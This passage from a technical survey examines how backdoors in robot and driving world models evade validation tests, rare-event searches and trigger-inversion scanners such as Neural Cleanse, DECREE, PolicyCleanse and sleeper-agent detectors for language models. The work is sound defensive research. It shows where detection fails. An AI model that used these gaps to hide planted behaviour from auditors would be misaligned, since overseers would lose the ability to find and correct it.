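The same calculation gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate per episode is r, the probability of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For rates above roughly 3/n, this probability is less than 5%, so the user can rule them out with 95% confidence. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is noticeably lower than 3/n when n is small. The limit is about 26% after 10 episodes without a failure, almost 6% after 50, and 0.02% after 15,000.

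This limit on failures applies only to episodes like those in the test, with the same controller, tasks and surroundings. It doesn't measure how the robot behaves when the trigger is present, because a model that fails every time the sticker is in view can still have a perfect record in any number of episodes without a sticker. The limit also doesn't apply in a setting where someone places stickers on purpose.

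The limit also applies only to failures that the test counts. In TwoRoom, the planner completed some episodes while following the attacker's target, and a user who counted only failed tasks would have recorded those episodes as normal. If a visit to the condition causes a recorded failure with probability s, n episodes with no recorded failure limit the rate of visits only to about 3/(ns).

Passing a short validation test is almost no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a checkpoint has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one episode in 5,000 and always causes a visible failure. A backdoored model would pass a 50-episode test 99% of the time. If a clean model always passes, a pass should lower the user's estimate only from 1% to 0.99%. The test is still worth running to measure ordinary performance.

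### States that only the controller explores

Even a validation set that covered every state the robot normally reaches would leave out many of the predictions the controller relies on, because a planner simulates far more steps than the robot takes. In the default setting that Riaño and colleagues used for Reacher, the planner simulates 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 for one plan. Because it keeps the sequences that score best, a model error can determine the chosen plan if it makes a bad sequence look good, but has little effect if it makes a bad sequence look worse.

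Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe the same problem for trained agents. An agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. They add that an agent may instead act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors.

The dilution formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 10% of the steps in the rollouts that decide the robot's action meet the trigger condition, where the error is 100 times normal. The mean error on those rollouts is 0.9e₀ + 0.1 × 100e₀ = 10.9e₀, while the mean on the validation set is still 1.001e₀. Both averages are correct, and they differ because trigger states make up a much larger share of the rollouts than of the validation set.

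Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this effect in models without a backdoor. They defined the model-simulator gap as

Δ = L_env − L_model

Here L_model is the squared distance to the goal that the model predicts for a plan, and L_env is the squared distance that remains after the simulator carries out the plan. A large positive gap, L_env − L_model, means that the plan looked better than it was. In a test on 50 unseen trajectories in a maze, the gap grew during optimisation for a planner that adjusts its actions by following the slope of the predicted cost. A second planner, which samples candidates and keeps the best, had practically no gap.

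Riaño and colleagues used a sampling planner in their backdoor experiments, so the maze result suggests that stray errors in a model without a backdoor would do the planner little harm, at least on a simple task. I don't think this is very reassuring about a backdoored model, because the attacker places its errors where they will change the planner's choice. The sampling planner did follow those errors when the patch was visible.

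As an extra validation test, a user with a simulator could carry out the chosen plans and compare the results with the model's predictions. This would cover the states that the planner steers toward, but still only in scenes without the trigger. The same comparison isn't possible while training an actor on imagined steps, because those steps have no real outcomes.

Prediction error is also an unreliable guide to control in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) traced this to training models for next-step prediction when the user wants good control. In their experiments, prediction accuracy and control performance were not always correlated. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, reports three checkpoints with one-step errors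 of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves. When the goal was 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as the error fell. For distant goals, the checkpoint with the lowest error performed worst.

In the same results, success fell from 94% to 26% when the goal was 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the drop to the planner's objective, so the predictions themselves may not be the cause. Either way, a user who chose a checkpoint by its validation error would have chosen badly for that task.

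The user might validate on more varied scenes. This could expose a trigger by luck, but the results would be hard to interpret. In tests with *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for evaluating dynamics models, mild changes to a scene sharply reduced planning success for most models. The prediction errors of successful and failed runs also largely overlapped. Without a matched clean control, a failure in an unusual scene would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor.

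### Clean scores of the published backdoored models

The three main studies of backdoored dynamics models all report scores on clean data. Riaño and colleagues did the most direct audit, comparing four poisoned checkpoints with seven clean ones. The table shows each group's median, with the interquartile range in brackets. Lower values are better.

| Measurement | Four poisoned models | Seven clean models |
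|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error × 1,000 | 1.026 (0.896–1.789) | 0.865 (0.764–0.945) |
| One-step error × 1,000 | 2.258 (1.963–3.644) | 2.010 (1.781–2.166) |
| Posterior-prior KL | 19.36 (17.31–25.15) | 17.24 (15.76–18.28) |

Three of the four poisoned models fell within the range of the clean models on every measurement. The fourth was a clear outlier. Its one-step error must have been at least 3.644, which is the top of the poisoned group's interquartile range and 81% above the clean median.

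The audit data did not contain the trigger, so p was zero and the differences in this table come from e₀, the error on ordinary steps, rather than from dilution. Poisoning raised the median of that error by 12 to 19%, depending on the measurement, far more than the 0.1% in the earlier example. This kind of audit can reveal damage to normal predictions, but an attack that does little damage will pass it. The poisoned medians lie just above the clean interquartile ranges, so a larger study might find a consistent difference between the groups, but classifying a single checkpoint would still be difficult.

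Four models are too few to estimate how often such an attack stays hidden. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The rate may not matter much in practice, because a supplier can discard a checkpoint that looks wrong and release another.

Measuring multi-step drift gave a similar result. Over seven predicted steps, the poisoned model drifted slightly more than the clean one, but Riaño and colleagues concluded that a user would need a paired clean model to distinguish the extra drift from normal variation between training runs.

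The backdoored models performed slightly worse on clean episodes in most cases. The planners' success rate fell from 81% to 78% on Reacher, from 88% to 87% on TwoRoom, from 90% to 82% on Push-T and from 72% to 67% on Cube. Each training run had 50 test episodes, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points at a success rate of 82%. A user who ran the test once could not reliably tell 82% from 90%.

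Actors trained on the backdoored model stayed within 2% of their clean baselines on Walker walk and Cheetah run, but did much worse on Quadruped walk. Their average return there without the trigger was 519, against 697 for actors trained on a clean model. The drop is about a quarter, nearly six times the standard deviation of the clean runs, and anyone with both figures would want an explanation. But a user who has only the downloaded checkpoint sees just the 519, and has to know what a good model would score to recognize it as low. Clean models also differ on this task. The unpoisoned model in the earlier trigger comparison, which had been fine-tuned further on clean data, scored 591.

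In the driving study, the scores on clean data were misleading. Shuai and colleagues measured the quality of predicted video with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They measured driving by the average distance between the recorded route and the closest of ten routes sampled from the action module. Lower scores are better on both measures.

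| Model | FID | Distance from recorded route |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on clean clips | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| 2.5% poisoned clips | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| 5% poisoned clips | 22.8 | 33.8 |

A developer who chose among these three models by best clean score would have chosen a backdoored one, whichever score they used. The scores don't show that poisoning improves a model. Shuai and colleagues describe them only as comparable, and they report one value per model with no spread between training runs. If repeated clean runs vary by six or seven points of FID, the apparent improvement is noise, and the developer could not use FID to detect a loss of the same size either.

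Huang and colleagues report that their backdoored systems retained at least 98.8% of clean performance. The lowest figure was for R2-Dreamer on DeepMind Control, which returned 800 with the backdoor and 809 without it. The backdoored version scored higher than the clean one in nine of the eleven combinations of system and benchmark. The largest gain was on RoboDesk, where TD-MPC2 returned 398 with the backdoor and 313 without it. The backdoored models went through a second stage of training, which may account for some of these gains.

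The 98.8% figure is less precise than it looks because each benchmark score averages two tasks and each condition had only ten episodes. On the finger task, DreamerV3 scored 679 without the backdoor and 663 with it, or 97.6% of the original score. Another test of the attack on the same task gave 654, or 96.3%. A user would be unlikely to notice losses this small in ten episodes.

A backdoored model can also occasionally produce the attacker's action without the trigger and still earn a high return. Huang and colleagues therefore measured a false-trigger rate, the share of trigger-free steps on which the action was within 0.10 of the target action. On the finger task, their backdoored DreamerV3 kept this rate within a limit of 0.05%, or one step in 2,000. The attacker can check the rate before releasing the model, but a user who doesn't know the target action cannot calculate it.

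## Searching for rare failures by simulation

A tester can use a simulator to produce rare states more often. For example, the tester can make upside-down mugs common in a simulated kitchen, watch what the robot does, and then correct the measured failure rate for how rare such mugs really are. The simulator has to be independent of the dynamics model under test. It provides the scenes and the true outcomes, while the model and its controller choose the actions. A failure can be a broken mug or a prediction far from the true outcome.

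### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of a scene x in ordinary use. Importance sampling draws n scenes from another distribution Q, called the proposal, and estimates the failure rate as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

h(x) is 1 if the robot fails in the scene and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/Q is the scene's weight. If the tester makes a scene 1,000 times as common as usual, a failure in it counts one-thousandth as much. The tester therefore needs to know both probabilities, which is easy when a simulator draws mug positions from a stated distribution but hard for photographs of real kitchens.

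Suppose the trigger condition holds in one scene in 100,000 (p = 0.00001), always causes a failure, and is the only cause of failure. The tester samples from a proposal that reaches it in 1% of scenes. If the weight is constant inside the condition, it is 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001. Then 10,000 samples give about 100 hits, and the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.001/10,000 = 0.00001. With 100 hits, the relative error is about 1/√100, or 10%. Plain sampling also needs about 100 hits for that accuracy, which takes about 10 million scenes.

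Weights are rarely this even. Suppose the condition has two halves, each with a natural rate of 0.000005, and the proposal reaches one half in 1 of every 100 scenes and the other in 1 of every million. In 99% of tests with 10,000 sampled scenes, the second half never appears. The estimate is then about 0.000005, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining 1%, a single hit with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

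If no sample from the proposal reaches the condition, every h(xᵢ) is 0. The estimate and the spread between samples are then both zero, so the usual error bar has zero width. A model without a backdoor would give the same result, so the tester can't tell from it that the search missed the condition.

Because an attacker can produce a planted trigger at will, finding one example of it matters more than knowing its natural rate.

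### Learning a proposal from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate f(x), the probability that an agent fails from starting condition x. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used records of earlier versions from the same training run. To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of starting conditions and runs the agent from the one with the highest f(x). To estimate the failure rate, the tester samples starting conditions in proportion to P(x)√f(x), which minimises the variance of the estimate if f is correct.

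They tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The first two rows of the table give the median over five agents. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimated failure rate is within a factor of three of the true one.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
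| First failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure took much less simulation than estimating the failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate must account for every way of failing. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once.

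The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues concede that it is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike, which I expect to be common with backdoors. For example, an early version of a driving model may hit walls on sharp bends, but that doesn't help predict that the finished model will ignore a rider in yellow. A user who downloaded a checkpoint also usually has no earlier versions to learn from.

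### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare condition through a series of less rare ones. The tester chooses a score s(x) that rises as a scene gets closer to the condition, and a series of thresholds L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K, where L₀ is low enough to admit every scene and L_K marks the condition itself. The probability is then a product:

Pr(s ≥ L_K) = ∏ₖ Pr(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

For the upside-down mug in the corner, the score might combine the mug's tilt, its distance from the corner and the opening of the gripper. The tester simulates 1,000 ordinary scenes, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ. The tester rejects any change that takes a scene below the lowest score among the 100, and accepts the others at rates that keep ordinary scenes more common than odd ones. After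 five rounds that each keep a tenth, the remaining scenes represent 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 of ordinary scenes. The tester has simulated thousands of scenes, plus those used to vary the copies, instead of millions.

This requires a score but no proposal in advance. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that designing a score requires detailed knowledge of what the failure looks like, and instead learns one from a network's internal representations. A bare record of failure or success doesn't work as a score, because every scene scores 0 until one happens to score 1, so there is no top tenth to keep. Uesato and colleagues ruled out subset simulation, a closely related method, for this reason.

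### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the system fail. This agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as the movements of other road users or the noise in a sensor. It earns more reward for likelier disturbances, and the largest reward for causing a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how the agent therefore learns to produce the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. The tester supplies a controllable simulator, a probability model of the disturbances and a definition of failure. The tester doesn't need to supply a proposal distribution, because the agent learns where to search, but it too learns faster from a graded measure of how close it came to causing a failure.

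Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that in practice it tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge of driving to the reward and found a more varied set of failures.

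A search for the most likely failure can easily miss a backdoor, because other failures, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out too late for any car to stop, are probably more common than the trigger. A tester with a matched clean control model could reward only failures that the clean model avoids, but few users have one.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Recent work on these estimates has mostly used language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a small model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given randomly drawn tokens. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once. They obtained the true rates from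 about 4.3 billion random inputs.

Two of their methods use importance sampling and follow the model's gradients towards inputs that make the target more likely. The simpler one, which adjusts each token separately, did better on smaller models, while the one that allows for interactions between tokens did better on larger models. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded internal activation into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so n recordings yield n² artificial activations. QLD estimates the target's probability as the share of these that would produce it, without searching for an input that does.

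Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but its estimates were often zero. Their measure of error is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates, which a tester looking for an unknown failure does not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros and needs no adjustment. Methods that search for inputs no longer performed best, because they so often failed to find an input that produced the rarest targets.

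Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations. Their score is the margin between the target token and the highest-scoring other token, and it changes smoothly. QLD tends to overestimate and splitting is less biased, so the better choice depends on how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate. Both methods work with activations that may not correspond to any real input. All the evidence comes from models of one to four layers. Some of the largest underestimates occurred where the assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tails, and a planted trigger could lie in such a tail.

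*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also applies importance sampling, in this case to harmful text. It obtains its proposal distribution by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful output. To do the same for a backdoor, a tester would need to know the direction associated with the attacker's chosen output.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. They measured the probability e that each prompt would produce a harmful response, even if the model usually refused. They converted each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log e), and took the ten highest scores in the test set. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line, so they fitted a line to those ten points and extended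 it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The forecast works when risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next, but a backdoor can be harmless on almost every input and near-certain to act on a few. At p = 0.00001, a test set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing a triggered case. Without one, the ten highest scores reflect only ordinary weaknesses, and the line extended from them does not account for the trigger. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which an attacker can easily violate.

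No published study seems to have used any of these estimators on a backdoored dynamics model. The language-model results still help gauge the difficulty, since Wu and Hilton's testers knew exactly which output to look for and could use gradients.

### Repeated rare conditions in hardware testing

Chip designers face a similar problem. Someone at a factory or design firm can add a small circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that corrupts a chip's output when several internal signals take rare values at once. In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) estimated that even a circuit of 451 gates allows about a billion triggers of up to four signals. They therefore drive every rare signal to its rare value many times and rely on the combinations occurring along the way, instead of testing each one.

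The algorithm starts with random test inputs and ranks them by how many rare values each produces. It then flips one input bit at a time and keeps a change if more signals take their rare values. It stops when every rare signal has reached its rare value at least N times, usually 1,000. If a trigger needs q independent signals with rare-value probabilities p₁ to p_q, the expected number of activations is

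S = cN × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With N = 1,000, c = 1 and every probability at 0.2, S is 200 for two signals, 8 for four and about 0.01 for eight.

The table shows averages over eight benchmark circuits. A Trojan counts as triggered if its condition occurred and as detected if its effect also reached a point where the tester could observe it.

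| Test inputs | Two signals: triggered | Two signals: detected | Four signals: triggered | Four signals: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard manufacturing tests | 75% | 58% | 20% | 13% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 99% | 88% | 89% | 72% |
| MERO | 99% | 94% | 94% | 83% |

MERO needed about 85% fewer inputs than the random test. But the "rare" values here occurred on up to 20% of random inputs, so four of them could occur together as often as once in 625 inputs, far more often than the triggers considered above. *DETERRENT* (2022) reports that MERO activated only 0.2% of triggers on a larger design, a MIPS processor. TARMAC, a method developed after MERO, searches for sets of rare values that can occur together and did 71 times better than MERO on average.

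The equivalent test for a dynamics model would record how each latent dimension varies in ordinary use, then repeatedly steer a simulator towards the extremes of each one. The hardware method doesn't carry over fully. Latent states are continuous, unlike a circuit's binary signals, and the trigger region may lie along a direction that mixes many dimensions. MERO also starts from a trusted design of the circuit, which a user with only a suspect checkpoint lacks. MERO can set every input bit, but someone testing a dynamics model can only arrange scenes and hope that the encoder maps them to the intended latent states. The tester could bypass the encoder by feeding latent states straight into the transition function, but might then be examining states that no camera image could produce, and would have no true outcome to compare with the prediction.

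As with Trojans, a test can trigger a backdoor in a learned dynamics model without detecting it, because a robot can finish its task despite a false prediction. A tester should therefore record prediction errors as well as failed tasks.

### Conditions that defeat a search

Splitting and gradient-based searches need a signal that grows stronger near the trigger condition. If the model predicts perfectly right up to the edge of B, the search has no signal to follow. The published backdoors also cause some errors near the trigger. In the driving study, a blue rider or a yellow bicycle caused some of the same false predictions as the yellow rider, so a search that had already reached riders and bicycles could have improved from there, but one that started from an empty road might never have reached them.

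Each further requirement multiplies the number of cases to test. Suppose a tester suspects that the trigger is a sticker, which could have any of 400 positions, 10 colours, 10 shapes and 5 sizes. If only one of these 200,000 combinations is the trigger, random sampling needs about 600,000 images for a 95% chance of including it. Running one prediction per image is feasible for a small model. If the false prediction also requires one of 20 possible actions, the number of samples rises to 12 million, and testing for a trigger that must stay visible for several frames takes still more computation. These numbers fall if the trigger also works at nearby positions or in similar colours.

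The calculation applies only if the trigger is a sticker. A simulator that contains mugs, tables and grippers will never produce a red patch or a magenta sphere unless someone adds one. Wu and Hilton suggest sampling from a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, however small. Such a distribution can produce any trigger, but over all possible camera images the probability could be so small that no practical search would find it. A simulator with simplified lighting may also fail to reproduce a trigger that depends on how a real lamp reflects off a real table.

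### The suspect model as its own simulator

A user without a simulator could run the search inside the dynamics model itself. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) plans this way when no simulator is available, but notes that reaching the goal in the learned model doesn't guarantee reaching it in reality.

A backdoored model's errors are worst where the tester most needs accurate predictions. When the yellow rider appears, the compromised video model predicts a clear road, so a search for collisions inside that model finds none. More samples only make the wrong answer look more certain. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same danger for models without a backdoor, whose errors can make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions. It proposes estimating the prediction error from real observations while the robot is running, which provides the outside evidence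 that a search inside the model lacks.

A second dynamics model can provide some of that evidence if a different team trained it on different data. Where the two models predict different outcomes for a scene, at least one is wrong, and the tester can set up that scene on a real robot to find out which.

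## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model

A user who has a model's weights can also search for a trigger by working backwards from the model's outputs, without simulating any scenes. Trigger inversion looks for the smallest single change that makes many different inputs produce the same output, then checks whether that change is abnormally small. For example, if the same 20-pixel patch makes a classifier label every road sign "speed limit", someone probably planted that response. The search requires some clean images but no example of the trigger. If it succeeds, the user gets something close to the trigger and can test the robot with it.

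### Neural Cleanse and its outlier test

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, runs a separate search for each label. A mask m has a value for every pixel, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced), and a pattern Δ holds the new colours. Together they change an image x to

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

For a label y, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise the average over the clean images of

loss(x′, y) + λ‖m‖₁

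The loss is low when the classifier gives the changed image the label y. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of replaced pixels, and λ sets how heavily large masks are penalised. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a planted trigger as a shortcut to the attacker's label, so the mask for that label should be much smaller than the masks for other labels.

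An outlier test decides what counts as much smaller. Let ñ be the median mask size across all labels, and let MAD be the median distance of the sizes from ñ. The anomaly index of the smallest mask, with size n_min, is

A = |n_min − ñ| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose a road-sign classifier has ten labels, with a median mask size of 99 pixels and a MAD of 11. If the mask for "speed limit" has only 20 pixels, A = 79/16.3 = 4.8. The usual threshold is 2, so the test flags the model.

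*Towards A Critical Evaluation* treats a model above this threshold as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the test doesn't give that probability. The 95% is the chance that a single normally distributed value lies closer to the median than the threshold. The test picks the smallest of ten values, which would cross the threshold in about a fifth of clean models if the values were independent. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoored models are.

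The search can flag a class that nobody poisoned, and it can miss a real trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For "airplane", the recovered pattern looked like an airplane. Such a pattern can work almost perfectly even if the class wasn't poisoned, because the classifier has correctly learned what an airplane looks like. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, even if the model doesn't use one of the cryptographic constructions that hide a trigger from every efficient search.

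*Pick your Poison* proposes a different score that compares the recovered pattern's effect before and after repairing the model. A planted pattern should lose its effect after the repair, while a natural one should keep it. This works only if the repair removes planted responses.

### Outputs without a list of classes

A dynamics model has no labels to search through. The user could instead divide the possible actions into a grid and search for a trigger for each one. The simulated walker has six joints, so five values per joint give 5⁶ = 15,625 target actions. The quadruped has twelve joints, which gives about 244 million. Neighbouring targets would also have almost the same smallest mask, so the outlier test would mostly compare near-copies.

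The user could instead search for any change that brings the outputs close together, wherever they end up. This takes only one search, but there are no other labels to compare the result with, so the user needs clean models of the same design to learn how easily a clean model's outputs come together. The size limit on the change also matters a great deal, because a patch that covers the camera's whole view makes every image identical and so brings any encoder's outputs together.

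Both approaches assume that the backdoor produces a single output. In the driving attack of Shuai and colleagues, the compromised model predicts the same road without the rider, so the false prediction differs for every clip. These predictions don't cluster around one point, so a search for such a point would probably miss the backdoor.

The user must also decide which output to examine. The action is closest to what the attacker wants. If an actor chooses the action, the search can follow gradients from it back to the image, but it can't do this through a planner's sampling and sorting, which have no gradient. The encoder's latent state is easier to search, but an unusual latent state doesn't by itself show that the robot will do anything wrong.

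### Two tests on dynamics models

Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to continuous actions and used the adapted version to filter the camera images of their backdoored DreamerV3 on the finger task. The defender had trusted clean data but didn't know the trigger or the target action. Huang and colleagues also adapted SHINE, which uses explanations of a policy's decisions to find the features that act as a trigger, then retrains the policy to rely on them less. In the table, a lower action error means the robot followed the attacker's target more closely.

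| Defence | Return without trigger | Return lost with trigger | Action error, sphere visible | Action error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654.4 | 50.28% | 0.0178 | 0.0076 |
| Neural Cleanse | 652.9 | 50.38% | 0.0187 | 0.0068 |
| SHINE | 438.4 | 54.40% | 0.0179 | 0.0059 |

Neural Cleanse changed almost nothing, and SHINE reduced the clean return by a third without weakening the attack. The attack's target was one fixed action, which should suit an inversion over actions, so the failure isn't due to a target that varies with the scene. The figures measure the robot's behaviour after filtering, so they don't show whether the search recovered the wrong pattern or the filter failed to remove the right one. The test covered only one task.

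Riaño and colleagues tested detection more directly by adapting DECREE, a 2023 scanner for pretrained encoders, which also have no labels. Their version searches for a bounded change that makes the latent states of many clean images similar. When they gave the scanner the latent state to which the attacker sends triggered images, it completely separated poisoned models from clean ones. The cosine between that target and the latent states the scanner reached was 0.51 to 0.89 for poisoned models and 0.03 to 0.20 for clean ones.

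A user wouldn't know the target, so Riaño and colleagues ran the search without it from six starting points and scored the consistency of the results. Poisoned models scored 0.66 to 0.95 and clean models 0.28 to 0.95. A threshold low enough to catch every poisoned model therefore flags some clean ones, and avoiding all false alarms means missing every poisoned model. The scores probably overlap because some patterns also make clean encoders map different images close together, and a scanner without a target accepts any such pattern.

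Scores below 0.66 came only from clean models, so a low score could be weak evidence that a checkpoint was not backdoored by this particular attack. Its usefulness depends on how many clean models score below 0.66, which a range doesn't show.

To find the missing target, a user could run the search towards many latent states from their own recordings and look for one that is unusually easy to reach. This would help only if the attacker's target were close to a state in the recordings, and it would bring back the problem of near-identical targets. There seem to be no published tests of this approach.

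### Searching for harm instead of a target

When the suspect model is a policy, a tester can search for any input that makes the agent do badly, without guessing the attacker's chosen action. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for simulated two-player games, such as a race to opposite finish lines. It searched for BACKDOORL-type backdoors, which are triggered by the opponent's movements. The tester can run the suspect agent in its game and see its rewards, but doesn't need its weights or training data.

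PolicyCleanse trains an opponent that earns reward when the suspect loses it. The opponent moves for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 while the tester adds up the suspect's reward. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent takes some time to fail. For humanoid agents, a fall counts as a detection. For four-legged "ant" agents, the total loss must exceed

T = median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD(R)

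where R holds the losses from 500 runs against an inactive opponent. The tester repeats the search from different random starting conditions and flags the agent if any search succeeds.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and body type. They report that PolicyCleanse identified every backdoored agent and flagged no clean ones. With only 50 clean agents in each setting, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

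All the backdoored agents used a recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps, while the clean agents in every game except sumo used a network without one. An agent with no memory can't respond to a sequence of past movements in the same way, so this difference could explain part of the separation between backdoored and clean agents. The sumo agents had matching designs, but the backdoored ones failed in response to almost any unusual movement, which made them easy to detect.

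A single search often failed. Across 500 starting conditions, the success rate was at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. Guo and colleagues report that three starting conditions were enough to detect every backdoored agent, but at a success rate of 11.6%, three independent searches would detect only 31% of backdoored agents, and detecting 95% would take 25 searches. The lower rates may come from harder variants of the attack, in which the triggered agent moves randomly or stands still instead of falling quickly. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card, so each additional search adds considerable computing time.

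Movements that PolicyCleanse recovered often differed from the real trigger but caused a similar loss of reward, which is enough for detection. But a search for lost reward can miss a backdoor that doesn't impair performance on the task, as in some of the TwoRoom episodes. It could also flag an ordinary weakness that an opponent has learned to exploit. Guo and colleagues concede that an attacker who prepares for PolicyCleanse can weaken it, though they argue that doing so would make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

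For a robot in a kitchen, the equivalent would be a second agent that rearranges the scene to make the robot fail. This resembles adaptive stress testing, except that the second agent isn't rewarded for choosing likely events.

BIRD reconstructs triggers for reinforcement-learning policies and fine-tunes the policy against them. *BehaviorGuard*, which proposes a competing method, compared BIRD with SHINE and Neural Cleanse. SHINE reconstructed triggers more accurately than BIRD and therefore defended policies better. Neural Cleanse did worse than a simple input filter, mainly because its reconstructions were poor. The comparison measures how well an agent performs after each defence, so it gives no detection or false-positive rate for BIRD.

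### Language models that reproduce their own triggers

Language models present a larger search problem, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker trains a model to output a fixed sentence, each word strongly predicts the next. A scanner can therefore try possible first words and check whether the model completes one particular sentence with unusually high probability across many prompts.

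A similar scanner for dynamics models could search the latent space for a region where one action looks far better than the rest, without first identifying which images lead there. It would have to distinguish planted regions from those where one action really is best.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by using training data that the model has memorized. The scanner needs only the model files and makes no assumptions about the trigger or the harmful output. It prompts the model with just the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different sampling settings, and collects the output. It then extracts recurring phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger.

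The test checks for three signs. In a poisoned model, the attention weights between the trigger and the rest of the prompt are low, so little information passes between them. The trigger also makes the output less varied and very different from the output without it. The low attention and the drop in variety were clearest when the model had learned to output a fixed sentence. Both were weaker when it had learned to write insecure code, which can take many forms and depends on the user's request.

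In 12 poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model, the training examples that appeared most often in the output all contained the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner had no false positives on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT. That sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 21%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger for the insecure-code backdoor in most of six models. It also notes that the scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and can miss those that vary with context.

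*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activated when the user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, rather than when they used a particular phrase. Of 512 texts sampled from the poisoned model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tests the idea that a poisoned model's outputs reveal its trigger, but it doesn't test the full scanner, which uses a special prompt and many sampling settings.

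Knowing the attacker's output helps less with such triggers than it did in the DECREE test. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the harmful action and wants to find what causes it. They looked for changes inside the model that produce the action and compared them with interpretable features. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned language model to output its trigger, which isn't possible with a dynamics model that outputs only latent states or images.

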